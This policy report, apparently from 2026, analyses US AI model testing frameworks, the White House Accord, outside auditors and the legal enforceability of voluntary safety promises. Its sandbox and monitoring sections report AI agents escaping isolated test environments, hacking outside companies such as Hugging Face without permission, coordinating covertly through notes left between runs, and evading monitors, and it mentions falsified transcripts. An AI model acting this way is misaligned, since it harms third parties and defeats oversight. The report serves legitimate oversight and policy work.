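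It is hard to establish which companies have joined. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the meeting on 4 August. Nolan adds Google and reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. However, no signed document is public, and on 12 August Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the administration had yet to explain when testing would begin. Reporters have mostly confirmed who attended, and a company can attend a briefing without promising to provide a model for testing.

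Some companies cooperated before there was a framework to join. OpenAI worked with the government before GPT-5.6's launch, and Google announced on 21 July that it had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

### CAISI's agreements and British access

Unlike the framework, CAISI's agreements have named parties and an official public description. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in August 2024. Their memoranda were not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). CAISI has since renegotiated both, and on 5 May 2026 it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The fullest account of the current terms is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

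| Term | CAISI's agreements as announced in 2024 | CAISI's agreements as announced in 2026 | Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Major new models | Frontier models, including some still unreleased | Models above a secret threshold of hacking ability |
| When | Before and after public release | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Safeguards | Not mentioned | Frequently reduced or removed | Not mentioned |
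| Subject | A range of risk areas | Capabilities and risks related to national security | Hacking |
| Who gets feedback | The developer, with British help | The developer and experts across government | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |

NIST writes that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, which describes a common practice rather than a requirement. A developer that provided only the finished model, with its safeguards in place, might not be breaking any agreement, although its testers would learn much less.

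The agreements also support testing in classified settings. Testers there can use material that would never go to a company's office, such as details of real weaknesses in government networks. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

Access after release matters because some weaknesses are found only when many people use a model. The Commerce Department imposed its June export controls three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, according to RUSI. A tester whose access ended at launch could not have helped with the bypass that prompted the controls.

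The purpose of the agreements has shifted. In 2024 NIST described collaborative research on evaluating and reducing safety risks. By 2026 it was stressing national security and the government's understanding of international AI competition, and its announcement no longer mentioned the British institute. Microsoft describes the purpose somewhat more broadly. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the company expects to test systems with government scientists "in ways that probe unexpected behaviors" and to build shared datasets and workflows with them. This plan comes closer than anything in Order 14409 to addressing the problem exposed in July, when agents did things nobody had asked them to do.

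It is unclear how CAISI's work fits with the new framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. The James Madison Institute saw no need for anything more than CAISI, since companies could share models with it a few weeks before release without a new law. CAISI has been the more open of the two channels, but days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy.

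The British institute's access is at least as deep, judging by its July test. It ran models with important cyber safeguards switched off and a live internet connection. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been on the market for about two weeks. Microsoft has an agreement with the institute similar to its American one. British testers' future access depends partly on Washington, because it is unknown whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner under the framework. If it can, British testers might have to wait until the American window closes. Conner's open questions include a worse possibility, that the framework might prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

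### A trigger tied to release

OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a window that opens 30 days before release would not have applied to it. The order might help by letting developers ask whether "model(s) under development" are covered, but the America First Policy Institute notes that it is unclear whether this would involve government access during development, or at what stage.

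The institute calls this the undisclosed-models loophole. It worries mainly about theft and about misuse by insiders. If a foreign government stole a model that US officials had never seen, its hackers could have better tools than American defenders. Testing at release also misses some developers entirely. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model.

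The institute offers three remedies:

- Officials could interpret the existing framework to include any internal model as soon as its capabilities match or exceed the best that the company otherwise has.
- The president could require top companies to submit such models.
- Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their internal models' benchmark scores, the computing power they devote to them and any known vulnerabilities.

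Reinterpretation is the easiest option, but participation would remain voluntary. Compulsory submission would close the gap, though De Mooy notes that an executive order can't impose new duties unless it enforces powers already granted by statute. Reporting would be the lightest burden on companies, and officials would at least learn that a powerful model exists. But it would have been too slow to prevent the July attack, because the break-in came only four days after OpenAI restarted its hacking tests.

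There is still a reasonable case for testing near release. Companies train new models constantly, and later training can change a model's behaviour, so a test of an early version may be out of date by launch. This is presumably why officials asked for nearly finished models. Testing near release is right for protecting customers, but to protect third parties such as Hugging Face, the government would need to know about a model before the company starts a dangerous experiment with it, even if the model is unfinished and the test results will go out of date. CAISI's evaluations of unreleased models suggest that some developers already accept earlier access, but how early is unclear from the public descriptions.

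### A scope limited to hacking

Order 14409 identifies covered frontier models using a benchmark that measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that is mediocre at breaking into networks would not be covered, even if it could give valuable help to someone making a biological weapon. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) likewise describes the planned tests as assessments of offensive cyber capability. By comparison, the July 2023 commitments covered five areas of risk.

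The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* includes the criticism that, judging by leaks, the framework does not seem to address many core safety concerns. The reported reference to "national security risks" could widen the scope, but this is unclear without a definition.

There are practical reasons to test only for hacking. Hacking ability is relatively easy to measure, since an attack on a test network either works or doesn't, and the NSA has the expertise to judge it. Hacking was also the danger that prompted the order. The America First Policy Institute would start with hacking and add similar benchmarks for biological weapons and other fields once models become sufficiently capable in them. This is workable if someone monitors those fields in the meantime, which CAISI can do under its broader agreements. But benchmarks take time to build, so officials who wait for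 an ability to appear before they start will be late.

Even for hacking, the benchmark measures only what a model could do to a target if someone asked it to attack. It doesn't measure whether the model will attack a target that nobody chose, as happened at Hugging Face. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in this respect, and the more obedient one would be much safer to test. A benchmark for single models also misses what groups of agents can do, such as the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that joined the July attack by sharing work on a message board. De Mooy argues that important capabilities increasingly come from systems of interacting models, and that a serious review would examine the tools and data they can reach as well as the base model.

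### A threshold that outsiders cannot check

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Campus Technology notes that published hacking tests could help malicious actors evaluate or improve their own systems. A developer that knew the questions could also train a model to score just below the threshold.

People who need to know whether the rules apply to them have trouble finding out. Theresa Payton, chief information officer in the George W. Bush White House, told Mitchell that no one really understood what would put a model in "the penalty box". *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that most lab staff have no security clearance, so even at a company that has been briefed, the engineers may not know the rules. Companies without an invitation are in a worse position, because they may have to decide whether to opt in to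 a framework they haven't read. Nolan also reports that smaller and open-source labs fear customers will come to prefer models that look "government-approved".

De Mooy proposes a public screen for AI models, so that developers know when to expect a review, and a classified test that decides the outcome. The precedent is export control, where, De Mooy explains, the US government has for decades published simple technical limits, such as the bit length of encryption keys or the performance of a processor, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. A company can check its product against the limit without knowing how the government would attack it.

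The amount of computing used to train a model is an obvious public screen, but it is not enough on its own. A developer can calculate it before training starts. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU AI Act uses 10²⁵. Computing is a poor measure of danger, as De Mooy concedes, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing and cheap additional training can make a finished model much more capable. A screen based on computing alone would miss a modest model with expert training in hacking. It would need a second criterion, such as a score on an openly available hacking test, which the government could publish without revealing its own test questions.

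This arrangement would give up very little secrecy. Neil Chilson, a critic of the framework at the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works.

A public screen would not show whether the secret test is sound. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises the order for having the same officials set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch their errors. It suggests appointing federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres already do classified work, so they could check the government's benchmark without making it public.

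A Semafor column argues that critics should not fear the government is hiding a sophisticated testing system, because none exists yet. It compares AI testing to aviation in the 1920s, when safety regulation still had decades of development ahead. This is plausible given how new the field is, but an immature test is more likely to contain mistakes, which strengthens the argument for letting someone outside the NSA examine it.

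### Safeguards off, internet on

Testers want access to a model without its safeguards because an attacker might bypass them or steal the weights. But a model without safeguards is more useful to a thief than the released version, and each additional tester creates another place to steal it from. In April, someone reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's system, which shows that the main laboratory's own defences may offer little protection. To reduce this risk, Order 14409 subjects government access to requirements on cybersecurity, insider risk and confidentiality. The reported access logs would serve the same purpose. A company could also avoid sending out copies by having evaluators work in its own offices.

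Internet access is more contentious. OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment, whereas the UK institute deliberately connected its test to the internet. In tests run by the company Irregular, the connection was a mistake that affected Meta as well as Anthropic. Nolan reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model got online during an Irregular test, broke into an unnamed company's systems through a vulnerability and made unauthorised changes. Irregular emphasised that the model had not escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for running dangerous software. That technical distinction is fair, but it probably matters little to the company whose systems the model altered.

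For a generation, security firms have kept their sandboxes off the internet to prevent damage outside them. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that by late August some specialists were asking whether AI testing should abandon that rule. Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, was among those who thought testers might have to give some models access to the internet, or to a realistic imitation of it, under controlled conditions. He reasons that a test must resemble a real attack to measure hacking ability well. A real attacker's agent can look up documentation, download tools and study its target, and a model tested without those resources may look weaker than it is. Officials who relied on that result could approve a model that is far more dangerous in use than it appeared in testing.

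The summer's victims, however, had not agreed to any of this. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, warned that there may be victims nobody knows about, which is credible because two of the organisations Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing. Irregular has an interest in the outcome, since it sells realistic tests and its own errors caused several of the incidents. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, was more resigned, saying that models are already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not".

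How much internet access a test needs depends on what it is meant to measure. The UK institute's challenge took place on simulated networks, so its agents needed the internet for information and tools but had no need to contact real people or alter real software. A tester could supply much of that information in a stored copy of selected websites. Where a live connection is necessary, the tester could restrict it to approved addresses. This restriction has gaps, because an agent can send data out in an ordinary request for a web page, and an approved site may let users post messages or upload code. GitHub, where most of the UK institute's trouble occurred, is a site that a tester might well approve. The case for a fully open connection is strongest for tests of long, improvised attacks, which also give an agent the most opportunity to act outside the test's limits.

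Labs and testers are already changing their practices, though the debate is not settled. The UK institute is building new network controls and real-time monitoring, Irregular is working with other firms on common standards, and Anthropic has asked its outside testers to accept stricter practices. OpenAI plans to monitor its most capable unreleased models more closely and aims to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes.

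A fast alert would have helped the British institute, where agents were active for up to three days before anyone noticed. It would have helped OpenAI less in June, when staff on duty received an alert but let the test continue. Nolan reports that OpenAI researchers have since traced the agents' coordination back to early May, when agents that were struggling with their tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. A monitor that examined each run separately could easily have classified such a note as ordinary work. To be effective, the new monitoring has to track what agents pass between runs, and someone has to be both authorized and willing to stop a test based on what it finds.

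NIST's May 2026 announcement about the testing agreements covers models without safeguards and work in classified settings. It does not mention internet access, live monitoring or who may halt a test, though the unpublished terms may address these.

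## Outside auditors, boards and the right to publish

Under Order 14409 and CAISI's agreements, a company gives its model to government testers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence instead has each company supervise its own models and hire an outsider to check that the supervision works. It doesn't require anyone in government to see a model. Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that the accord uses "super intelligence" to refer broadly to AI.

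### The four layers

The Accord is a single page of text with a page of signatures. President Trump posted it on Truth Social, his social network, late on 29 September 2026. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino lists in this order:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developer intends) during training and deployment. The monitoring includes risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
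2. An internal team. Staff check that "all of the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended", and that the company fixes the problems they identify.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator. An outsider assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. The committee oversees the teams that run the controls, receives their reports and those of the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes identified problems.

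The internal controls include a clause about the summer's breaches, which says companies should ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post published as *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The drafters could hardly have banned all hacking, because companies have good reasons to let a model attack a practice network. But the word "unintended" makes compliance depend on what the company intended, while a system's owner cares whether the access was permitted. A ban on access without the owner's permission would have been clearer and no harder to comply with.

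The Accord improves on the July 2023 commitments and Order 14409, which depend on a release, because it includes training. Its controls would therefore apply to a research model while the company was training it. They might lapse afterwards if a company reads "deployment" to mean public release, because a finished model that only employees use would then be neither in training nor deployed.

The Accord is also weaker than the 2023 commitments on outside testing. In 2023 the companies promised that independent experts would help test their models. Under the Accord the outsider, whether called an auditor or an evaluator, examines the company's controls rather than its models, so a company could satisfy all four layers without letting any outsider find out what its model can do.

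The signatories already took some of these measures in some form or had promised them before, according to both *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) and *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Deutscher added that existing guardrails do not always work, citing the Hugging Face breach.

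### Signatories and absentees

Trump and representatives of six companies signed. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Later White House statements list SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX.

Microsoft and Amazon are the most notable companies that did not sign, since both made the July 2023 commitments and signed the European code. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, attended the White House lunch that day, but AMD did not sign. Safe Superintelligence did not sign either, although it has released nothing and a promise about training would matter most for such a developer.

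Those present disagreed about how much they had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu describes the text as deliberately light-touch. That would be a reasonable start if the companies later filled in the details, and the Accord commits them to meeting regularly to establish standards and best practices.

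### The December deadlines

The Accord set no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after the six companies met its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the task force. Stan sets out what each company agreed to do.

| What the company has to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
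| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Auditors have no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive the auditor's report three years later and still have met every deadline on the list. The technical controls have no common date either, because each company announces its own timeline. The board committee's meeting is only an aim, and the shared standards the companies promised to work out have no deadline.

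It is also odd that each company hires its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to apply. This may be for a practical reason, since a good auditor needs time to learn how a laboratory works and could warn the company if a draft standard is too vague to check. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later be judging its own work. The directors have a similar timing problem, because a committee that meets in January will almost certainly have no finished outside audit and will be reviewing compliance based on what the company's own staff tell it.

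### What makes an audit meaningful

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI systems, and so has a commercial interest in strict rules about who may do such work. The criticism is still sound, because two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour, and a customer or regulator would struggle to tell them apart.

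#### A standard to audit against

An auditor compares what a company does with what it ought to do. Under the Accord, the company sets that standard, because the outside auditor assesses whether controls are operating as the company intended. If a company intends its monitoring software to inspect one test run in a hundred, and the software does so reliably, the auditor would find that the control is working.

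Such an audit could miss a great deal. OpenAI's alarm worked in June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but staff let the test continue. An auditor who checked only whether the alarm worked would have found no problem. The company needed a rule about which alarms should stop a test, and an audit can reveal that the rule is missing only if the auditor judges the company against an outside standard.

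Deutscher reports that a startup called AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits last year, with input from several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives from large firms. AIUC has since joined the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, in offering an assessment that combines AIUC's certification with a SOC 2 examination, an established report on how well a service company protects its customers' data. The assessment includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents, which Desai regards as promising. Testing every quarter suits products that change so quickly. However, SOC 2 reports are meant to reassure a company's customers, and Hugging Face was not complaining as a customer in July. A frontier lab would need a standard that also protects outsiders from its experiments.

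The signatories may write that standard themselves at their regular meetings. They know more about the controls than anyone else, so excluding them would be a mistake. But six companies that have to agree on a minimum have a strong incentive to set it at what they already do.

#### Access to the evidence

The summer's investigations suggest that an outside auditor needs raw records, the freedom to choose which ones to examine, and interviews with the staff who handled the alarms. Anthropic's staff missed a break-in on their first search even with complete access to their own records, and METR found falsified passages in some of the OpenAI transcripts it evaluated. An auditor who received only a summary, or a sample the company had selected, would have done worse than either.

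The Accord sets no minimum for any of these. Desai describes a related problem with scope, in which a developer hires a firm to examine a narrow set of controls and receives a favourable report. If the main risks lie outside that set, customers may mistake an accurate but limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system.

#### Who chooses and pays

Companies can apparently pick their own evaluators, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Desai proposes that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before work begins and submit to independent quality review. Desai warns in particular about firms that judge controls they helped design.

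American company law has dealt with the same conflict in financial auditing. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's auditor has answered to a committee of independent directors, which hires the auditor and sets the fee. The law also bars the auditor from designing the client's financial information systems. The Accord already calls for a suitable committee, and one more sentence could have put it in charge of hiring the AI auditor. As written, the committee only has to oversee the work and receive the reports.

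There is also experimental evidence that it matters who chooses the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers arranged for someone else to assign the auditors, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much assignment alone achieved. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so an AI auditor has more room for favourable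 judgement calls.

#### Freedom to publish

Zuckerberg said on the day of the signing that auditors would check the companies' procedures and report back to their boards. TechSpot notes that the companies do not seem to have to publish the findings. This is a step back from July 2023, when a similar promise at least included public reports on each significant new model.

Confidentiality is useful because staff speak more freely to an auditor whose notes will stay private, and because a detailed account of a weak control could help an attacker. Financial auditors handle this by publishing a short opinion and giving the details to the directors. An AI auditor could do the same, with a public statement of what it examined, what it left out, its conclusion and any serious problem still unresolved. Desai similarly asks for reports that state their scope, limitations and material findings. Without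 a public statement of this kind, people will know that a company has an auditor but not whether the auditor has concerns.

#### A duty to fix what the auditor finds

The Accord is strongest here because it makes both the internal team and the board committee responsible for making sure the company deals with identified problems. The July 2023 commitments included no such duty. A route to the directors is also valuable when executives are the obstacle. On the day of the signing, as Basu recounts, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent committee would have given staff another place to take those warnings.

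However, the duty has no time limit, and the company can keep using a model while it works on a repair. There is no equivalent of the Seoul pledge not to deploy a model whose risks the company cannot reduce far enough. Desai also notes that a developer might dispute a serious finding or press the evaluator to narrow the scope. If that pressure succeeds, the committee never learns of the original problem and cannot order a repair.

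The committee's independence will vary by company. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on the board. A director there would need unusual confidence to try to delay a major model.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signatories have since made arrangements that go further than the Accord requires. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff members access like that of its own employees. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They are METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour), Transluce (which builds tools for investigating what AI systems do) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings).

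| | The Accord | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | One auditor or evaluator, apparently of the company's choosing | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | No minimum | Employee-like access | What falls within each assessor's agreed scope |
| Whether they can publish | No public report required | Yes, and Anthropic cannot veto a report | Yes, independently |
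| What the company can hold back | Anything | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it can also request delays |

Employee-level access helps assessors find problems that nobody has thought to ask about. Someone inside the company can notice an odd remark in an internal discussion, look up the records behind it and ask a colleague what happened. An assessor with an agreed scope may have to stop where that scope ends. The scope of METR's Hugging Face investigation, for example, excluded OpenAI's handling of the earlier warnings. But a well-drawn scope gives each assessor a clear question to answer, and readers can hold the assessor to it.

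OpenAI's plan has the advantage of using different kinds of evaluators. A group that studies a model's internal workings may notice deception that a group watching its behaviour would miss, and four organisations are harder to win over than one. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish, so much depends on METR's six people. They can read only a tiny fraction of Anthropic's hundreds of millions of transcripts, so they will rely on software to choose which ones they see, and they ought to test that software before trusting it.

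Anthropic's terms on publication look better. A company can reasonably call almost all of its internal information confidential, including the results outside readers would most want, so a power to redact confidential information could be very broad. Allowing only "narrow" redactions is a tighter limit, as long as the company is not the only judge of what counts as narrow. Either arrangement could also adopt a safeguard from METR's Hugging Face report, which stated whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions.

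OpenAI's right to request delays is harder to judge. Security researchers routinely postpone publication so that a company can repair a flaw before criminals learn about it, and an assessor should do the same. But a finding about a model quickly loses value once the model is on sale. A request to delay does little harm if the assessor can refuse it, but an assessor who would risk next year's access by refusing may feel obliged to comply.

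METR now works inside both companies, so it could notice a fault they share. This matters because one fault can affect several companies, as happened over the summer when Irregular's test environment let models reach the internet in tests for several clients. Whether METR can warn one company about a fault it finds at the other will depend on both companies' confidentiality terms. A sensible agreement would include an exception for urgent dangers.

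The wording "auditor or evaluator" would probably let either company count METR towards the Accord's requirement. METR is strongest at assessing models and companies' arguments about them. Checking whether controls operate properly, as the Accord requires, is closer to the work of the assurance firms. Desai concedes that neither kind of expertise automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. The companies would do better to hire both an evaluator such as METR and an assurance firm.

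### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Five days after Anthropic's announcement, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an example of what an outside reviewer can achieve. The review assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from models that act on aims their developer did not intend.

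METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but its reasons were less reassuring than that conclusion suggests. A model might pose little risk because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, because safeguards would stop it, or because training has given it acceptable aims. METR relied mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

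The conclusion relies on the model's weakness, so it will go out of date sooner than one that relies on safeguards. Safeguards can in principle improve along with models, but the weakness disappears once the company builds a stronger model. METR's October publication describes the situation in July, and applying its verdict to Anthropic's next model would require repeating the analysis.

METR also separated its own best guess from what Anthropic had demonstrated. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still find the evidence for it inadequate, and anyone deciding whether to deploy a more capable model needs to hear both opinions.

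The most important reservation was that METR was not confident the assessment's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high before any assessment, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. If it would catch a high risk nine times out of ten, a reassuring result cuts the chance to about 1 percent. If it would catch a high risk only three times out of ten, the same result leaves the chance at about 7 percent. Readers therefore can't judge how much a reassuring result should lower their estimate of the risk unless they are told how good the method is at detecting it.

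#### What the withheld examples changed

Examples left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader with only that evidence would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

There may have been a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing how a monitor failed can show people how to evade it. The damage was limited because METR could tell readers that the examples indicated weaker monitoring than it had seemed. A right to publish conclusions is useful even when the company can withhold the facts behind them. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, though, and they cannot tell how much weaker the monitoring is. A second reviewer with access to the same examples could check that judgement without making them public.

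The review also shows which questions outsiders can answer well. METR's August investigation dealt with an attack that had already happened, so its staff could compare explanations with a record of what the agents did. In October it had to judge the chance of a catastrophe that has never occurred, so it had no such record. Reviewers can find a gap in a company's argument, or evidence that the company's public account is too favourable, but no method yet exists for showing that a model is safe, however much access they have.

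### Reviewers who need an invitation

All of these reviewers work inside a company with its permission, which it can presumably withdraw. Critics argue that such reviewers will go easy on their hosts even if nobody asks them to. METR's staff partly conceded this in August, admitting that concern about future invitations had influenced some of their judgement calls. They had taken no payment from OpenAI. Refusing money does not solve the problem, because an organisation whose purpose is to study frontier models values access more than a fee.

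METR's defenders can point to what it has published. Its August report on the Hugging Face attack reflected worse on OpenAI than the company's own account did, yet OpenAI chose METR as an embedded assessor less than three months later. The October review criticised Anthropic's evidence in unflattering terms. A reviewer also needs a reputation for candour, because praise from a reviewer known to be lenient would be of little use to the company.

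This reply is fair as far as it goes, but it comes from two companies under intense public scrutiny after a summer of break-ins, when dismissing a critic would have looked terrible. It is weak evidence of how companies would respond in a quieter year. It is no evidence about companies that never invite a reviewer, or about any criticisms that METR softened before publication, which outsiders cannot count.

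Anthropic likened METR's six staff members to resident bank examiners, the government officials who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's position, because examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot send them home, while METR has no legal right to remain in the building. METR can, however, speak to the public, whereas examiners' findings mostly stay confidential. American national banks also pay fees that fund their main regulator, which suggests that a reviewer can take money from the companies it reviews if they can neither choose nor dismiss it.

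A voluntary agreement could provide some of that protection. The company could grant reviewers access for a fixed term of several years. It would still be free to end the arrangement early, even to get rid of a critic, but it could promise to announce that it had done so and let the reviewers publish their own account of why.

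## Whether a broken promise can be enforced in law

An outside reviewer can tell the public that a company has broken a promise, but only a court or regulator can force the company to do anything about it. Many people assume that neither has any power over a voluntary promise. The argument for that view has four premises:

1. No statute requires the company to do what it promised.
2. No contract gives anyone a remedy if the company fails to do it.
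3. Nobody has standing, which is the right to bring a case.
4. Nobody has specified a penalty, so a court would have nothing to impose.

All four premises were true, or very nearly true, of the White House commitments when companies made them in July 2023. Even then, the argument had a gap, because it covers only the duty to keep a promise. Companies also have general duties not to mislead or endanger people, and a public promise can help prove that a company breached one of them. Since 2023, new statutes have also weakened the first premise.

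### What a contract needs

An American court will usually enforce a promise as a contract if it meets three conditions. The terms must be definite enough for a judge to tell whether a party has kept them. Each side must give or promise something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. The parties must show by their words and conduct that they intend to be legally bound.

The joint pledges do badly on all three requirements. A judge would struggle to enforce phrases such as "as appropriate", which the Seoul signatories used repeatedly. The Accord's December deadline for engaging an auditor is more definite. But the government made no obvious promise in return, and a signature at a White House event is weak evidence that a chief executive intended the text to be legally binding.

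Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, courts sometimes enforce a promise made for nothing in return if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. The doctrine would rarely help the victim of a runaway test. Hugging Face would have to show that it acted differently because of OpenAI's pledge, such as by leaving its servers less protected, which no sensible company would do.

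CAISI's testing agreements come closer to being contracts, since they have named parties and a plausible exchange of access for expert feedback. However, the 2024 memoranda were not legally binding, so the parties did not intend to be bound. CAISI has not published the full text of the renegotiated agreements or the three it added in 2026, so their legal form and each side's right to withdraw are unclear. If they are also non-binding, a developer could stop providing models at any time and CAISI could stop testing them, although any separate confidentiality agreement would probably still bind both.

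Even a binding agreement would need a useful remedy. Courts normally award money for the loss that a broken contract causes, but the loss from a missed test is hard to value. A judge can instead order the company to allow the test, but a 30-day testing window could easily close before the first hearing. The parties could avoid this problem by agreeing that the company will not release a model until the tester has had its full period. The tester could then ask a court to stop the release, which is a clearer request than compensation for a missed test.

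### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI has signed a court-enforceable agreement with a government, although it covers the company's structure rather than outside testing. In October 2025 OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state and could have objected. The two sides recorded their terms in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

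That is the same label that Anthropic and OpenAI used for their non-binding agreements in 2024, so a document's name is little guide to whether it is binding. In this one, the attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for OpenAI's undertakings. The signatories confirmed that they had authority to bind their sides. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

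Several of the terms concern safety. On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists parallel conditions, including advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

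Some of these terms would be much easier to enforce than others. For example, OpenAI agreed that within a year a second director, besides the committee's chair, would sit only on the nonprofit's board. A judge could quickly check whether that had happened. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that follows the restructuring, noted in September that OpenAI had not yet named the second director, with several weeks left before the deadline.

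Proving that directors had put profit ahead of the mission in a safety decision would be far harder. On-call staff, rather than directors, let the hacking test continue in June, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had been told about earlier escapes. The agreement sets out who has the final say on safety and what they may consider, but not which tests a model must pass or how securely the company must contain it. A careless decision made for proper reasons might well comply.

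The agreement also applies only to its two parties, so Hugging Face could not expect to sue under it. Still, it is a counterexample to the second premise. A government can obtain an enforceable safety promise if it has something to offer in exchange, and California could offer its consent to a restructuring that OpenAI badly wanted.

### A broken promise as a false statement

Consumer protection law can apply where there is no contract. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and every state has a similar law. Since 1983, the FTC has treated a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company received anything in exchange for its promise or meant to be bound by it.

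Breaking a promise is not necessarily deceptive, because a company can make a promise honestly and later change its mind. But if the company never intended to keep the promise, it lied about its intentions. A company can also mislead people about its current practices, for example by saying that it monitors its agents during tests when no monitor is running. A promise can become misleading later if the company leaves it on its website after quietly abandoning it.

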